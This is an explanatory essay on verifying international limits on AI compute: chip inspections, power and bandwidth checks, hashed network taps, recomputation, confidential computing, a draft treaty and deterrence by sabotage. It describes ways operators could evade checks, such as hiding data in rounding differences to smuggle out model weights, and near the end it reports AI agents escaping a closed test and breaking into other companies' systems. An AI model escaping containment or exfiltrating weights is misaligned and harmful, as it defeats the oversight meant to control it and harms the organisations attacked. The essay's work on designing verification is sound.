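Other parts of safeguards would be technically easy to copy, but no institution exists to carry them out. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) matched 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and discussed three in detail. Krawec rated a full hardware inventory from every data centre, which is much closer to real safeguards, low for feasibility because no agency has the power to demand one. A public database of news and documents about AI development rated highest because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

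### Counting chips and cutting the power

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments granted access. Inspections would reveal a site's location and size but little about its models. Inspecting the largest sites also looks affordable, since Epoch AI's catalogue lists 99 of them, while the IAEA covers more than 1,300 nuclear sites with 350 inspectors.

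Inspectors on such visits can't establish what the chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a crude fallback: the operator switches off any chips whose work inspectors can't verify, and the inspectors confirm that those chips stay off. They therefore expect control of declared sites to keep working even if compute thresholds fall a long way. That seems technically right, but a large data centre may be serving banks and hospitals, and its government would be reluctant to shut it down if inspectors couldn't verify its work.

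### Six layers of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to check limits on AI while the chips keep running. They consider sites that use thousands of AI chips for months, and describe six sources of evidence, or layers.

| Layer | What it could establish | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and model ran | Little, if both sides trust the chip |
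| Network taps | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Little, if the data stay with the operator |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the total work fits the declared jobs | Roughly how busy the site is |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever the informant chooses to tell |
| Interviews with staff | Gaps and contradictions in the official account | Technical secrets, if questions range too widely |
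| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Whatever the spies can find |

Each layer should be able to expose a violation on its own. If six independent layers each had an even chance of catching a cheat, the cheat would escape them all less than 2 per cent of the time. But the three technical layers all depend on nobody tampering with equipment inside the building. A cheat who got past the guards might defeat all three at once, raising the chance of escape to 12.5 per cent.

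Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work for AI, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### Power meters and slow connections

A chip draws more electricity when it works harder, so a site's power use should match the jobs its operator has declared. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 150 kW (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). But a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way.

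Software is better at recognising AI training when it combines power readings with data on network traffic and chip use. In one set of tests it was 95 per cent accurate across ten kinds of model. But the operators in those tests were not trying to fool it, and Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work. No one has published a false-alarm rate for power readings alone.

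Inspectors could instead make a large training run impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would be fast enough to carry text for customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training.

Suppose each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes 17 bits. A group then needs to send

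128 × 2,000 × 17 ≈ 4.4 million bits a second

An update for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights is 16 trillion bits. Sending one would take about six weeks, and a training run normally needs a great many updates.

The limit would have to be strict. Commercial services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, and a connection with enough bandwidth for that could carry the same update in 11 hours. Developers are also learning to train with fewer exchanges, and 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations on their own in about seven and a half months. Still, this method is one of the more practical ideas for catching or preventing very large runs, because it needs no access to code and only small changes to existing equipment.

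### Fingerprinting the traffic

A network tap could give inspectors much more detail. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a system that works like this:

1. A device at the edge of the data centre reads everything that enters or leaves and computes a hash of each piece. A hash is a short string that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them.
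2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later pick hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into a secure facility, which reports only whether they fit the declared work.

If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in 1,000. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the site, so the method suits the largest data centres. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the traffic into and out of a data centre would add less than 0.01 per cent to its upfront cost. Tapping the far heavier traffic between the chips inside would be harder.

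In warhead inspections, each side suspected the other's electronics. The design also addresses this problem. It uses optical splitters, which are simple pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, to let the operator see exactly what the inspectors' device sends out, so neither side has to trust a chip the other made.

A network tap at the edge of a data center can't detect work that stays inside. It makes the results of a secret training run hard to smuggle out, but an operator might be content to use the model on site.

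### Running the work again

Inspectors would check a record by repeating the computation in the secure facility. For a training run, the developer would save the model's weights at intervals. Inspectors would choose an interval, start from the weights saved at its beginning, and see whether the declared code and data produce the weights saved at its end. A match would show that the declared work was real, but the chips could also have done undeclared work.

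Rerunning a developer's computations to check them requires the weights, the code and often the training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for this purpose. Both sides would inspect its equipment, and only the results of the checks would leave the building.

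Repeating a computation can give a slightly different answer, because chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. An operator can therefore hide messages in the differences that inspectors tolerate. In a 2025 experiment with a 30-billion-weight model, Rinberg and colleagues (cited in Cankaya et al.) reduced the room for hidden messages to about 0.1 bits per token, less than 0.5% of what an unchecked operator could send, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

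Even a tenth of a bit adds up. If 200,000 chips each write 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel carries

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to smuggle out a model of 1,000 GB in under three days. That is a worst case, with every chip fully busy and the operator controlling all the outputs. The best remedy is to remove the differences. In April 2026 DeepSeek published software that gives identical results each time, apparently with little loss of speed, so this part of the problem may be close to a solution.

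### Whether a rival could trust the chip

Some advanced AI chips already support confidential computing. These chips keep data encrypted while they work and sign a statement about which code they are running, so an outsider can check the code without seeing the data.

Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated a confidential check of this general kind. Each party could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organisation, and none had to show its data to the others. Harack thinks similar methods could already support checks on commercial models. He would not rely on them for state secrets, because confidential computing was not designed to resist an all-out attack by the United States or China.

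A rival would also have to trust the company that made the chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have little reason to believe a signature from an American chip, and the United States would have little reason to believe one from a Huawei chip. Today's versions also aren't practical for running the largest models at scale, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting that May.

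Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace some of this trust. They let an operator show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Producing a proof has usually taken many orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself, though the gap has narrowed in the past two years.

Ansari argues that inspectors only need a chip that shows when somebody has tampered with it, not one that is impossible to tamper with. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle. However, by the time inspectors find a broken seal on a chip, someone may already have copied the model.

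### How close any of this is to use

Engineers had started building test systems by the summer of 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes how Lucid Computing, a start-up, lets a government-funded team try to defeat verification methods on a set of H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures and successes. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the work should show which combinations of methods survive an attack and at what cost. Both companies have an interest in the field's success, and neither account gives results.

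Ansari's April 2026 review rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from usable now to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records, which show who used how many chips for how long, are usable now. But the mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as operation counters that an owner can't alter, are among the least developed. An H100 chip counts its operations, but its makers designed the counters for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software.

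Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If chip companies started now, the mechanisms would become common between mid-2032 and late 2034. This delay is a problem for Baker's original argument, which relied on mechanisms in chips. Harack and colleagues say external devices could come much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work.

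Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They assume that training will spread over many sites and that methods will improve quickly. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armies won't open them to inspectors. These forecasts come largely from people who want verification systems to exist, and a good deal of doubt is reasonable until attackers have tested the equipment.

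### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence could wipe out humanity, has drafted a full treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
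- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs are free of both.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and each check the other's compliance. People could keep using existing models. The halt could last for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely.

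These limits are far stricter than any current law. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the limits would prohibit training it again.

The limit on unmonitored chips would become less safe if training methods kept improving. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But if the number of operations needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, an ability that took 10^24 operations when governments signed the agreement would take 2.8 × 10^22 two years later, and the same 16 chips could perform those in 50 days.

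The treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods, which would probably be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors would rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers. The *Progressive* case suggests that it is hard to suppress ideas people can work out for themselves.

Hidden chips are the other weak point. A thousand H100s could reach the 10^24 limit in 29 days, in a building that could look like a hospital from above. Inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips that companies have already sold before the rest of the system could work. The draft would combine sales records, intelligence, power data and surprise inspections to find them.

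Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposed treaty. The world would give up useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would surrender its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. Whether the treaty seems proportionate to a reader will depend on how likely that reader thinks extinction is.

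They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The history of arms control suggests that politics will matter more than the size of the danger. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I got 59 and New START 57, but the Biological Weapons Convention got only 19, although it covers weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. The researchers attribute the high scores to rivals having equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the gap is large.

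Agreements among many countries had weaker checks, even for equally dangerous weapons. This is a problem for Scher and colleagues, who want every country to join because a halt by the United States and China alone might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. The United States would also give up more than China by stopping, because it had about five times as much high-end computing power, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve estimate.

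### After a violation

An inspector who finds a mismatch first has to decide whether it is a violation or an equipment fault. If a million checks a day each had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, inspectors would get about 100 false alarms daily. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating. But excusing every fault could let cheats pass off violations as faults. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, to follow until they found the cause.

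Cankaya argues that a system can deter cheating without being perfect, because a country that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time. Cheating doesn't pay if

d × L > G

where d is the chance of detection, L the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating. If L is smaller than G, no inspection system can deter a violation, even if it catches every one. North Korea decided that a bomb was worth more than whatever other governments would do to it. A state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority might make the same judgement.

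Governments would have less time to respond than in the nuclear cases, because a forbidden training run may finish in days and someone could then carry the weights away on a disk. Some proposals include switches that would shut the chips down remotely, but a government breaking a treaty could expel the inspectors and disconnect the switches.

Scher and colleagues would start with familiar measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt the offending project.

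In their 2025 proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no major power would let a rival gain control of superintelligence. It would sabotage the rival's project before that happened, with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. The idea has the advantage of needing no treaty and little trust.

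Critics object, with good reason, that a government can't deter a project it can't see, and that neither side knows how much progress would provoke an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but METR and Anthropic have struggled to agree on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. A government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack a harmless data centre, or wait too long to act.

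Sabotage also does less lasting damage to AI than to a nuclear programme. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in a single raid, and a reactor can't be copied. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips and delay the next model, but the developer could keep copies of the weights elsewhere. The attack might also start a war between nuclear powers. Attacks can make inspection harder too. The 2025 strikes on Iran wrecked enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to find out what had happened to the uranium. Sabotage therefore seems a poor replacement for a treaty, though it may work as a last resort to back one up.

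### Where diplomacy stands

Pressure for an agreement grew in the summer of 2026, some of it from inside the AI companies. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into at least two other companies' systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company paused training, and Altman said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt.

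A week later, staff at the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On its first day, 1,134 people signed it, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). Baker had recommended roughly this preparation three years earlier. The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves, and a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors.

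Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. When asked in May 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Good verification would address that worry, but not the Trump administration's broader objection to global control of AI.

The United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board has written a brief on verifying frontier AI, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. The brief covers how developers train their systems, what the systems can do, and whether safety tests took place.

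In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. As The Next Web reported, the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Without a common limit, inspectors would have nothing definite to check.

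Two weeks after the Paris Call, Guterres asked governments to agree on a global framework within a year. If they met that deadline and gave inspectors access, the inspectors could start counting chips almost at once, and the first network taps might be ready, but secure mechanisms inside the chips would still be years away.
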